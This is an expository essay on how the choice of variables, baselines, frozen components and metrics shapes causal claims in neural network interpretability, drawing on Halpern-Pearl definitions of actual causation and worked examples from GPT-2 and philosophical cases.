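# How choices of variables and baselines shape causal claims in interpretability

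## A neural network as a system of equations

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain why a neural network produces the outputs it does. Many of its findings are causal claims, for example that a particular input word or group of neurons caused the answer. Researchers usually test such a claim by changing the suspected cause, running the network again and comparing the two outputs. They must decide what counts as one part of the network and what replacement value to give it, and either decision can affect the result. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) set twelve neurons of a small language model to zero, which cut the model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%. Giving the same neurons the values they take on other capital questions changed almost nothing.

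Both results are correct. Explaining how both can be correct requires defining exactly what it means to change one part of a system and leave the rest alone.

### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables and equations, where each equation gives one variable's value as a function of others. The biologist Sewall Wright worked with such equations in the 1920s, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl later gave the framework its present form. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) formally defines a model as a signature, which lists the variables and the values each can take, together with a set of equations. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, so only the remaining variables, called endogenous, have equations. The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program. For example,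 X = U + Y sets X from the values of U and Y, but changing X does not change Y.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if someone presses it, 0 if not), and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. With the gas on high and the igniter pressed, the gas level, flame and meat are all at 3, which for the meat means well done. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations as they are. Setting the flame to 1, for example, replaces its equation with Flame = 1. The meat is then rare, at 1, but the gas level is still 3, because intervening on the flame affects the variables that depend on it but not its causes.

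A neural network fits this description without any forcing. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small one as

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

Here X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are layers of activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes) and Y is the output. X is exogenous and the rest are endogenous. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form for any number of layers, each a function of the one before. The equations are deterministic, so the input and the intervention together determine every activation.

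Suppose, for a worked case, that the input is a single number x, that each hidden layer has two neurons, and that the network scores two possible answers:

- H₁: a = x + 1 and b = 2x
- H₂: p = 2a and q = max(0, b − a)
- Y: the right answer scores p and the wrong answer scores q

On the input x = 2, the first layer gives a = 3 and b = 4. The second gives p = 6 and q = 1, so the right answer leads by 5. If we set a to 0, the equation for a no longer applies. Neuron b stays at 4 because it does not depend on a. In the second layer, p falls to 0 and q rises to max(0, 4 − 0) = 4, so the right answer now trails by 4, and the intervention has lowered its lead by 9.

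In medicine or economics, most of the work goes into finding the equations. Halpern and Hitchcock distinguish two things an investigator may not know: the causal model itself (does smoking cause cancer?) and the facts of the case (did this patient smoke?). Someone studying a neural network knows both. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) write in *The Hydra Effect* that "we know the causal model with complete certainty", down to individual parameters. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, contrast neural networks with weather, brains and economies, whose smallest parts scientists cannot read and overwrite exactly.

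Two researchers who disagree about which part of a network caused an output seldom disagree about the equations. Some disagreement is sampling error, since published effects are usually averages over many prompts, but more runs reduce it. By a standard bound that Asiaee uses, 738 independent runs are enough to estimate the average of a score between 0 and 1 to within 0.05, at 95% confidence. The remaining disagreement comes mostly from choices each researcher made before running anything. Halpern and Hitchcock argue that once a modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are right, but there may be no objectively right set of variables to choose.

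Even complete knowledge of a system's wiring can leave much about how it works unsettled. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) took an exact simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I, removed its transistors one at a time and checked whether it could still start each of three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, which would imply that certain transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call that finding "grossly misleading". The transistors do simple jobs such as addition, which one game needed and the others did not. The interventions were exact, but the results misled because the experiment used "starts Donkey Kong" as the effect and a single transistor as the unit.

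### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. From then on each token position carries a running total, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output:

stream after layer l = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

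*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the residual stream to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and layers exchange information only by reading from it and adding to it. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another. Each attention layer runs several heads in parallel and adds their outputs together. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately and contain the units that researchers usually mean by "neurons".

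After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. A logit difference is the logit of one token minus the logit of another. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, so a difference of 0 means that the model gives the two tokens equal probability. The right answer's lead in the worked case above is a logit difference.

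### The indirect object task

To compare methods, researchers need a behaviour that is simple enough to take apart and that a real language model has learned by itself. The one they have used most comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who studied how GPT-2 small completes this sentence:

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

GPT-2 small is a 2019 OpenAI model with twelve layers of twelve attention heads each. The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong one is "John", the subject. A short rule solves every sentence of this kind: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random, so a researcher can change the names without changing the grammar.

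Over 100,000 such prompts, the model's average logit difference between the two names was 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher probability 99.3% of the time. Yet the average probability of the right name was only 49%, presumably because much of the rest went to words other than the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small on the same task. Scoring probably accounts for much of the gap from 99.3%. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if "Mary" was more probable than "John", whereas a model that must produce the expected next token can also fail by ranking "the" highest.

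### Four choices behind a causal claim

Anyone who claims that a certain attention head causes GPT-2 small to answer "Mary" has chosen the variables, the baseline, what to hold fixed and the output metric. The two-layer example is small enough to vary all four. Its actual input is x = 2. The value 2 in the table is the value a and b would both have if the input were x = 1.

| Variable changed | New value | Held fixed | Logit difference | Probability of right answer |
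|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | | 5 | 0.993 |
| a | 0 | nothing | −4 | 0.018 |
| a | 2 | nothing | 2 | 0.881 |
| a | 0 | q, at 1 | −1 | 0.269 |
| a and b as one | 0 and 0 | nothing | 0 | 0.500 |
| a and b as one | 2 and 2 | nothing | 4 | 0.982 |

The choice of variables determines which interventions are possible. A component is any part of a network that the researcher treats as one variable, such as a neuron, a head, or a whole layer. In the example, setting the entire first layer to zero lowers the logit difference by 5, while setting neuron a alone to zero lowers it by 9. The effect is larger in the second case because b is still active and raises the wrong answer's logit. The equations don't determine which division into components is correct. They don't fix the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream either. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, together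 with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. McGrath and colleagues intervened on whole layers and conceded that this was probably too coarse.

Sometimes researchers intervene on a different variable from the one they intended. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two ways of programming the instruction "zero out head h". An attention layer computes each head's result, then multiplies all the results by an output matrix, which mixes them. Zeroing a head's share before that matrix removes the head. Zeroing the same-numbered slots afterwards, which is an easy mistake to make, removes a mixture of contributions from every head. On a copying task, the per-head effects from the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. This is a programming error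 that can be fixed by moving a line of code, unlike the choice between heads, neurons and layers, which has no such fix.

The baseline is the value, or distribution of values, that replaces a variable's actual value. Ablation replaces a component's activation with a baseline to remove its information, while activation patching replaces it with the activation from another input. In the example, neuron a looks three times as important with a baseline of 0 (a fall of 9) as with a baseline of 2 (a fall of 3). Wang and colleagues call zero arbitrary, since later parts of the network may rely on a component's average output. Using a value from another input can put the network in a state that no input could produce, as happens in the example when a is set to 2 and b stays at 4.

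A further choice concerns everything downstream. After changing one variable, a researcher can let the consequences run through the whole network or hold some other variables where they were; the values at which they are held are the contingency. McGrath and colleagues define both versions for a change in a variable Z from z to z′, given an input u:

- total effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u | do(Z = z))
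- direct effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′, M = m(u))) − Y(u | do(Z = z))

In Pearl's notation, do(Z = z′) denotes an intervention. M stands for all variables other than Z and Y, and to measure the direct effect, the researcher holds them at m(u), the values they had on that input. Setting a to 0 has a total effect of −9. Holding q at 1 shrinks the effect to −6, and holding p fixed as well reduces it to zero, because a affects the output only through p and q. In a transformer, by contrast, a component at the last token position has a direct route to the output through the residual stream, so its total and direct effects can both be large and still differ.

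The output metric is the quantity used to measure the effect. In the example, patching a with the value 2 reduces the logit difference by 60%, from 5 to 2. The same run lowers the right answer's probability by only 11%. A researcher who checks only which answer ranks first will record no effect.

Published studies differ in all these choices. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) breaks an ablation experiment on a transformer down further, into six decisions: how finely to divide the network; whether to intervene on components, the connections between them or whole paths; which value to write in; at which token positions to intervene; whether to destroy the signal or restore it; and whether to do so inside or outside the circuit, the set of components and connections thought to carry out the behaviour. The choice of metric is separate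 from these six. The paper compares seven well-known studies and finds that no two made the same six decisions.

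## Tests for whether an event was an actual cause

In the two-layer example, setting neuron a to 0 changed which answer scored higher. The conclusion that a's value caused the network's answer is a claim of actual causation, because it concerns one event on one occasion. The general claim would be that neurons like a tend to raise the scores of right answers. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, illustrates the difference with smoking. The 2015 example treats "smoking causes lung cancer" as a general claim, and the statement that thirty years of heavy smoking gave one particular man cancer last year as a claim about an actual cause. Structural equations determine what would happen under each intervention, but we need a further definition to decide which actual events were causes.

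### The but-for test

The simplest test is whether the outcome would have happened without the suspected cause. David Hume stated a version of it in 1748, and courts use it, as the "but-for" test, to decide whether an act caused an injury. In a structural causal model, running the test means intervening once on the suspected cause and checking whether the outcome changes.

Suppose that lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a lit match, and that the forest burns only if both happen. With 1 for "happens" and 0 for "doesn't", Fire = min(Lightning, Match). Removing either one prevents the fire, so the but-for test correctly counts both as causes. Now suppose that either is enough by itself, so that Fire = max(Lightning, Match). Removing only one no longer prevents the fire, so the but-for test counts neither as a cause.

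The test also fails when one cause prevents another from taking effect, which philosophers call preemption. *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock, 2001) describes a trainee assassin who shoots a victim dead while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee's bullet killed the victim, yet the victim would have died without it. The same failure can occur in GPT-2 small, which has backup attention heads whose contribution grows when a researcher disables other heads.

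In the best-known case of preemption, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's was just as well aimed and would have shattered it a moment later. Nearly everyone would say that Suzy's throw broke the bottle and Billy's did not. Under the but-for test, however, neither throw is a cause, because the bottle would have shattered even if only one of them had thrown.

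### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

In 2001 Halpern and Pearl proposed applying the but-for test under contingencies, with some other variables held at chosen values. If we hold the match at "not dropped", the forest fire depends on the lightning. Deciding which contingencies to allow is hard. If Suzy had not thrown, the shattering would have depended on Billy's throw, so a definition that allowed every contingency would also count Billy's throw as a cause.

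Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations* (2005), gave a revised definition with three clauses. Let X be the suspected cause, which may be one variable or several, let x be its actual value, and let φ be the outcome. In a given model, with given values of the exogenous variables, X = x is an actual cause of φ if all of the following hold:

- **AC1.** X = x and φ both actually happened.
- **AC2.** We can divide the endogenous variables into a group Z, which includes X, and a group W, and choose a new value x′ for X and values w′ for W, so that:
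  - (a) setting X to x′ and W to w′ makes φ false;
  - (b) setting X to x and any subset of W to w′ leaves φ true, even if we also return any subset of Z to its actual values.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 is obvious. AC3 excludes irrelevant parts of a cause. Without it, dropping a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of the fire. AC2(a) is the but-for test under a contingency. AC2(b) excludes Billy as a cause by ruling out contingencies that interfere with the process that actually led to the outcome.

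Halpern and Pearl added the words "any subset of W" to AC2(b) in 2005, in response to a counterexample by Mark Hopkins and Pearl. In the example, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots. A loads the gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. Under the 2001 definition, A's loading the gun is a cause of the death, because the death depends on it in the contingency where B shoots and C doesn't. The 2005 definition requires the death to follow from A's loading even if we apply only part of that contingency. If C doesn't shoot and B behaves as he actually did, the prisoner lives, so A's loading is not a cause. A cause is always a single event under the 2001 definition, but *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) showed that the 2005 change allows a cause to consist of several events.

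In 2015 Halpern replaced AC2 with something shorter and left the other clauses alone:

- **AC2 (2015).** There is a set W of variables and a new value x′ for X such that setting X to x′, while holding W at its actual values, makes φ false.

This version lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. AC2(b) becomes unnecessary, because if X and the other variables all keep their actual values, nothing has changed and the outcome still happens. Halpern's reason for the restriction is that people who blame Suzy point to what actually happened, which is that her rock hit the bottle and Billy's didn't.

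Any event that passes the plain but-for test is a cause under all three definitions. A cause under the 2015 definition can consist of several events together. Halpern calls each of these events part of a cause, and he proved that each is a cause under the 2001 and 2005 definitions. The converse is false, so the 2015 definition is the strictest of the three.

The total and direct effects that McGrath and colleagues measure in language models are two special cases of the 2015 test. The researcher freezes nothing to measure a total effect, and freezes everything except the component and the output to measure a direct effect. If either intervention changes the model's answer, the component's activation was an actual cause of that answer. If neither does, the activation may still have been a cause, because freezing a different set of components might reveal the dependence. GPT-2 small has 144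 attention heads, so for any one head there are 2¹⁴³, or about 10⁴³, sets of other heads to freeze. A researcher can show that a head was a cause by finding one set that reveals the dependence, but must rule out every set to show that it wasn't. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single event is a cause under his definition is NP-complete, so every known general method can take exponentially long.

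### The rock-throwing story in three variables and in five

The simplest model of the story has a variable ST for "Suzy throws", BT for "Billy throws" and BS for "bottle shatters", with the equation

BS = max(ST, BT)

Both children threw, so all three variables are 1. To test Suzy's throw under the 2005 definition, we put BT in W and set it to 0. If ST is also 0, the bottle survives, which satisfies AC2(a). If ST is 1, the bottle shatters whether BT is 0 or back at 1, which satisfies AC2(b). Suzy's throw is therefore a cause. The equation is symmetric in ST and BT, so Billy's throw is also a cause by the same argument.

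Under the 2015 definition, we can set ST to 0 but must keep BT at 1, so the bottle still shatters. The same happens if we set only BT to 0, so neither throw is a cause by itself. Setting both to 0 saves the bottle, so the pair of throws is the cause and each throw is part of it.

Neither definition has picked out Suzy, and with this model neither could. The equation has the same form as the one for the forest fire that either lightning or a match could start, and it would fit equally well if both rocks had hit the bottle at the same instant. The remedy is to add SH for "Suzy's rock hits" and BH for "Billy's rock hits the intact bottle". Halpern and Hitchcock write the equations as

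SH = ST
BH = min(BT, 1 − SH)
BS = max(SH, BH)

With both children throwing, SH = 1, BH = min(1, 0) = 0 and BS = 1. Under the 2015 definition, we set ST to 0 and freeze BH at its actual value, 0. Then SH = 0 and BS = max(0, 0) = 0, so Suzy's throw is a cause. If we set BT to 0 instead, BH remains 0 and SH remains 1, so the bottle still shatters. The bottle could survive only if SH were 0, but we can freeze ST and SH only at their actual value, 1, so Billy's throw is not a cause. It isn't part of one either, because Suzy's throw is enough alone and the pair of throws therefore fails AC3.

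The 2005 definition gives the same answers in more steps. With BT held at 0, the bottle shatters if Suzy throws and survives if she doesn't, and returning SH or BH to its actual value while she throws makes no difference. For Billy, the contingency has to prevent Suzy's hit, for example by setting ST to 0. Whether the bottle shatters then depends on his throw, as AC2(a) requires. But AC2(b) also requires the bottle to shatter when he throws and BH is returned to its actual value of 0, and it doesn't, because neither rock hits it. Moving BH into W wouldn't help, since holding BH fixed blocks the only path from Billy's throw to the bottle.

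| Model | Event | 2005 definition | 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three variables | Suzy throws | cause | part of a cause |
| Three variables | Billy throws | cause | part of a cause |
| Five variables | Suzy throws | cause | cause |
| Five variables | Billy throws | not a cause | not a cause |

Halpern and Hitchcock justify including BH by comparing it to evidence in a murder trial about which side the bullet entered from. Anyone who blames one gunman rather than another has to point to some fact that would have been different if the other were to blame. Halpern and Pearl raise the suspicion that SH and BH were added to produce the desired result, and they respond with a model that does not represent whose rock hit. At every moment, a rock hits if someone has thrown it and the bottle is not yet shattered, and the bottle is shattered if it was already shattered or a rock hits it now.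 Given that Suzy's rock arrives at the first moment and Billy's at the second, her throw comes out as a cause and his doesn't. This is a fair response, though the modeller still has to include the order of arrival.

With BH frozen at 0, the situation that shows Suzy's throw to be a cause is one in which Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle but doesn't hit it. The model's own equation for BH rules this out. Patching neuron a alone produced the same kind of mismatch in the two-layer example.

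### How the range of possible values matters

Each variable in the rock-throwing story has only two values, so it can be changed in only one way. When variables have more values, the result can depend on which ones the model includes. Halpern describes two companies that pollute a river, A with 100 kilograms and B with 60, when 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. Under the 2015 definition, only A's dumping is a cause, because A's 100 kilograms kill the fish whatever B does. Under the 2005 definition, B's dumping is not a cause if A could only have dumped 0 or 100 kilograms, but it is a cause if A could also have dumped 50, because the fish would then die with B's 60 kilograms and live without them.

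Freezing other variables at their actual values removes this problem for A's amount, but the suspected cause still needs a new value, and every version of AC2 accepts any value that works. In the two-layer example, neuron b was 4 when the right answer led by 5. Setting b to 0 raises that lead to 6, which suggests that b played no part in the right answer's win. Setting b to 10, its value on the input x = 5, makes q = 7 while p stays at 6, so the wrong answer wins. Under the definition, b = 4 was therefore an actual cause of the right answer's win. In a network whose activations can take any real value, very many components would qualify this way. An experimenter who chooses a single baseline applies a narrower test than the definition and may get a different answer.

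### Why causes of causes need not be causes

David Lewis, whose work in the 1970s gave the counterfactual theory of causation its standard form, handled preemption without contingencies. On his account, one event causes another if a chain of events connects them, each depending on the one before. The victim's death does not depend on the trainee's shot, but it depends on the bullet's flight, which depends on the shot. This makes causation transitive by definition, so if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C.

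Hitchcock rejects transitivity, using an example that he took from a draft by the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking caused the survival, but it would be strange to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive. The story needs two equations:

Duck = Boulder
Survive = max(1 − Boulder, Duck)

Boulder, Duck and Survive are all 1 in the actual case. If we set Duck to 0 while the boulder still comes, Survive = 0, so ducking is a cause of survival. If we set Boulder to 0, Survive = 1 whether Duck is 0 or 1, so the boulder is not a cause under the 2005 or the 2015 definition. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023), which defines causation somewhat differently, reaches the same result.

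In the trainee assassin case, Hitchcock holds fixed the fact that the supervisor did not shoot, instead of using Lewis's chain. With that fixed, the victim would have lived if the trainee had not shot, so the trainee's shot counts as a cause of the death. The same test does not count the boulder as a cause of survival. Halpern's definition later singled out Suzy in the same way.

Causation can also fail to carry through a chain, depending on how the outcome is described. Halpern and Pearl discuss a patient whom one doctor treats on Monday and whom a second doctor would otherwise have treated on Tuesday. One dose cures and two doses kill. Monday's treatment causes the second doctor not to treat the patient, and that omission causes him to be alive on Wednesday. Yet Monday's treatment doesn't cause him to be alive on Wednesday, since without it he would have received his single dose on Tuesday.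 It does cause him to be well on both Tuesday and Wednesday. So an event can cause a specific outcome without causing a less specific one that follows from it. Likewise, a component can be a cause of the exact logit difference without being a cause of which answer ranks first.

The boulder affects the hiker's survival by two routes, by threatening him and by making him duck. *Why so? or Why no?* (2009), a paper on explaining the results of database queries, uses a related definition of cause and finds it transitive when the first event can affect the last only through the middle one. Under the Halpern-Pearl definitions, having a single route does not always make causation transitive. In another of Hitchcock's examples, taken from Michael McDermott, a dog bites a right-handed terrorist's right hand, so he presses the detonator with his left. The bite affects the explosion only through how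 he presses the detonator. It caused him to press with his left hand, and pressing with his left hand, as opposed to not pressing at all, caused the explosion. But the bite did not cause the explosion, because without it he would have pressed with his right hand. Transitivity fails because the middle variable has three values, and the first link compares pressing with the left hand to pressing with the right, while the second compares it to not pressing.

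Patching head A can change the activation of head B, and patching head B can change the model's answer, without head A having any effect on the answer. Activations can take many values, and the change that A makes in B may not be one that affects the output. To find out, the researcher has to patch A and check whether the answer changes. If it does, there is little dispute that A was a cause. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) notes that even philosophers who deny that causation is always transitive accept transitivity in simple chains where the last event depends on the first.

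### Are the definitions fitted to a few intuitions?

Halpern and Pearl judge a definition by its intuitive appeal and by how well it handles examples. Clark Glymour and colleagues objected in 2010 that philosophers arrive at such definitions by generalising from their intuitions about a tiny fraction of the possible cases. The number of possible cases grows quickly as causes are added, which supports their objection. There are 16 possible rules connecting two two-valued causes to a two-valued outcome, and 2³² (more than four billion) for five such causes.

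In their own example, five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the last four agree and the first differs, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so the group goes. Under the 2005 definition, all five votes are causes of going, including the three against it. Under the 2015 definition, only the first person's vote is a cause by itself. Halpern's intuition is that only the first two votes are causes, and he recovers this answer by adding variables for which of the three rules decided the result. The larger model is defensible because the rules are a real part of the story. But Halpern had the answer before the model, much as the objection would predict.

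Intuitions can also differ between stories with identical equations. In their review of Halpern's 2016 book *Actual Causality*, Rosenberg and Glymour imagine a gang leader who shoots a victim and orders an obedient follower to shoot at the same moment. Either bullet alone would kill. Under the 2015 definition, the leader's act is a cause of the death, and the follower's is not even part of a cause. Rosenberg and Glymour call this "morally intolerable". But they accept the same result for a machine in which one component, stuck at 1, forces a second to 1, and either is enough to produce a wrong output. Their reason is that replacing the first component repairs the machine and replacing the second does not.

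That concession gives defenders of the definitions their best reply. Halpern admits that he knows no way to prove a definition right and aims only to show that his is useful, and for machines, engineers can test usefulness. A neural network is much closer to the machine than to the gang, because its equations are known and nobody's guilt depends on which attention head counts as a cause. The reply is weaker when there is nothing to repair. When GPT-2 small correctly answers "Mary", a researcher can't confirm the cause by repairing a part. The researcher can still report which component they changed, what value they gave it, and what they froze meanwhile, and anyone with the model can check that report without first agreeing on a definition of "cause".

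## How adding, merging or redefining variables changes the causes

Adding two variables to the rock-throwing example changed Billy's throw from a cause to a non-cause. The larger model was consistent with the smaller one and added only whose rock hit the bottle. If adding more variables could make his throw a cause again, a modeller could get either answer by choosing when to stop adding them.

### Adding variables

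In 2010, Halpern and Hitchcock guessed that adding variables changes what counts as a cause only if the new variables create new paths between the old ones. Adding a small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire lengthens a path without creating one, so the lightning remains a cause. In the rock-throwing story, adding variables for whether Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit creates a third path, from Suzy's throw, through her hit and Billy's miss, to the bottle.

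*Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2014) shows that adding variables can make an event alternate endlessly between cause and non-cause, even when the additions are conservative, meaning that they leave every relation between the old variables unchanged. The construction starts with two unrelated variables, A and B, which are both 1. B is 1 whatever A is, so A is not a cause of B.

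1. Add X₁, which is normally 1, and let B be 0 if A and X₁ are both 0. While X₁ is 1, A still makes no difference to B. In the contingency where X₁ is 0, however, B depends on A, so A is now a cause under the 2005 definition.
2. Add Y₁, which copies X₁. B is now 0 if A, X₁ and Y₁ are all 0, and also if A is 1 while X₁ and Y₁ differ. They never differ unless someone intervenes, so the old relations still hold. But AC2(b) requires B to stay at 1 when A is 1, X₁ is 0 and Y₁ returns to its actual value of 1. X₁ and Y₁ then differ, B becomes 0, and A is no longer a cause.

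Adding X₂ and then Y₂ repeats the cycle, which can continue indefinitely. Even under the 2015 definition, A alternates between being part of a cause and not being part of one in the same models.

Each time A becomes a cause again, it is through a contingency that gives a new variable an unusual value. Halpern therefore ranks situations by normality, meaning how typical they are, and allows only contingencies that lead to a situation at least as normal as the actual one. He also assumes that it is abnormal for a new variable to depart from the value its equation gives it in the actual case. Under these conditions, conservative additions can change a single event's status at most once, from cause to non-cause, as happened with Billy's throw.

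The guarantee does not cover causes made up of several events. In Halpern's counterexample, two scanners record one person's vote, and another device registers a vote if both scanners do. The candidate wins if the voter, the first scanner or the device has the value 1. In the original model, the first scanner's reading is a cause of the win by itself, so the minimality clause rules out the two readings together as a cause. After a variable is added for whether that scanner records a vote nobody cast, the first reading is no longer a cause by itself, but the two readings together are. Adding a similar variable for the device means that the pair is no longer a cause either.

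Halpern admits that his assumption about normality is strong, since it treats the actual values of the new variables as normal. He defends it by arguing that the variables people leave out usually have their expected values and so go unnoticed. This is more plausible for examples with rocks and bottles than for neural networks, where researchers leave out most activations because there are too many to include.

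Adding variables can also correct a result without changing the definition. Under the 2001 definition, loading a gun that nobody fired was wrongly counted as a cause of the prisoner's death. Adding a variable for whether B fires a loaded gun corrects this without the 2005 amendment. Halpern proved that suitable variables always exist, but they can be very artificial, and a modeller is not always free to add them. For example, when Beer and colleagues used the definition to trace software errors, the program's specification determined the variables.

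### Changing a variable's possible values

A sergeant and a major both order their soldiers to march, and the soldiers march. They obey any officer, but if two orders conflict, they obey the higher-ranking officer. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that a model cannot represent this rule if each officer's variable has only the values 1 for "orders them to march" and 0 for "gives no order", because the orders can then never conflict. Halpern and Hitchcock add the value 2 for any other order. The soldiers' action then equals the major's order if there is one, and otherwise the sergeant's.

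The extra value changes the causes, although the model still has the same three variables. Under the 2015 definition, with two values, the two orders together are the cause and each order is part of it. With three values, the major's order is a cause by itself, because the soldiers would not have marched if he had ordered something else, and the sergeant's order is no longer part of any cause. Under the 2005 definition, the sergeant's order is still a cause, because that definition allows the contingency in which the major gives no order.

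The number of values a variable needs depends on what else is in the model. In another of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, a homeowner's front door is stuck and opens only if he gives it a hard push. Two values, for pushing hard and not pushing hard, are enough to explain why the door opened. If the model also includes a burglar alarm that any push sets off, the variable needs a third value, for an ordinary push.

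The choice of values can also exclude a cause. On a simple counterfactual theory, a man's birth causes his death, since he could not have died without being born. Suppose he dies just before his eightieth birthday, and the model's outcome variable has the values "dies then" and "goes on living". Both values apply only if he was born. No value covers the case in which he wasn't, so his birth cannot be a cause in the model.

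### Merging variables

Total cholesterol is mostly the sum of two components, low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong, 2022) describes a trial in which one group of patients keeps a high total through diet and another keeps a medium total. The medium group is 20% less likely to develop heart disease. Dong argues that this result has no causal interpretation, even without confounding or random error, because LDL promotes heart disease, HDL protects against it, and different mixtures can give the same total.

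Suppose, with coefficients invented for illustration, that

risk (%) = 10 + 0.1 × LDL − 0.2 × HDL

and that a patient starts with a total of 180. There are many ways to raise it to 200:

| Change | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 130 | 50 | 180 | 13% |
| LDL only | 150 | 50 | 200 | 15% |
| both equally | 140 | 60 | 200 | 12% |
| HDL only | 130 | 70 | 200 | 9% |

Setting total cholesterol to 200 can therefore raise the risk by two points or lower it by four. Dong calls this kind of intervention ambiguous. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes how a reader of the literature would encounter the ambiguity, finding some diet studies in which cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease and others in which it lowers it. The results agree once LDL and HDL are separate variables.

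The same thing can happen in the two-layer network from the first section, where a = 3, b = 4 and the right answer leads by 5. Suppose a researcher merges the two neurons into their sum, 7, and lowers the sum to 4. If a falls to 0, the right answer trails by 4. If b falls to 1 instead, the right answer still scores 6 and the wrong answer's score drops from 1 to 0, the lowest it can go, so the lead rises to 6. Spirtes's *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* raises a similar concern about brain imaging, where researchers group thousands of tiny regions into larger ones and may mix regions that do different things.

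Merging variables is harmless when the outcome depends on the components only through their sum. Whether an intervention is ambiguous therefore depends on the effect under study, as Dong stresses. Total cholesterol might be a good variable for some other illness. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021) show in *Variable Definition and Independent Components* that badly defined variables can also mislead the standard algorithms that infer causal relations from data.

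### Translating one set of variables into another

Merging LDL and HDL loses information because the two components can't be recovered from their sum. A translation replaces one set of variables with another from which the originals can be calculated, so no information is lost, but it can still change which variables cause which.

Let X be an employee's starting salary and Y the current salary, in thousands:

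X = U₁
Y = X + U₂

U₁ and U₂ are exogenous and unrelated. With U₁ = 30 and U₂ = 5, the employee started on 30 and now earns 35. If the employer had offered 32 at the start, the current salary would be 37, so X causes Y. Now describe the same employee by the starting salary and the total raise since then, D = Y − X:

X = U₁
D = U₂

Neither the starting salary X nor the raise D causes the other. Anyone who knows X and D can work out the current salary Y, so the two models contain the same information, and they give the same result for every intervention. In both, a higher starting salary leaves the raise at 5, and changing only the current salary is the same as changing only the raise. One model has an arrow from X to Y and the other has none between X and D, but these describe different effects, so they don't conflict.

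Other translations also change what it means to intervene on one variable. Spirtes takes two particles whose positions along a line, z₁ and z₂, are independent and have no effect on each other. He then describes them by two mixtures:

S = 2z₁ + z₂
T = z₁ + 2z₂

If z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 3, then S = 7 and T = 8. Moving the first particle to 0 changes S to 3 and T to 6, so intervening on one position changes both mixtures. Likewise, raising S to 10 while keeping T at 8 requires moving both particles, the first to 4 and the second to 2.

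The mixtures S and T have a correlation of 0.8 if the positions have equal variances, although neither mixture causes the other. The positions aren't hidden common causes of S and T, because S and T only redescribe them at the same moment. This conflicts with the usual assumption that correlated variables have some causal connection, which much causal inference from data relies on. A researcher who measured only S and T would probably look for such a connection. In another of Spirtes's examples, translation turns a system in which one variable drives another into a loop in which each variable depends on the other.

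Spirtes grants that the positions may be the real variables in the particle example. The particles are in different places, so someone can move one without touching the other, whereas changing S alone requires two coordinated movements. But inflation and gross domestic product, or intelligence and personality, do not occupy separate regions of space. People also don't usually know which variable they are manipulating. One drug might change only LDL, while another changes total cholesterol and leaves the difference between LDL and HDL as it was.

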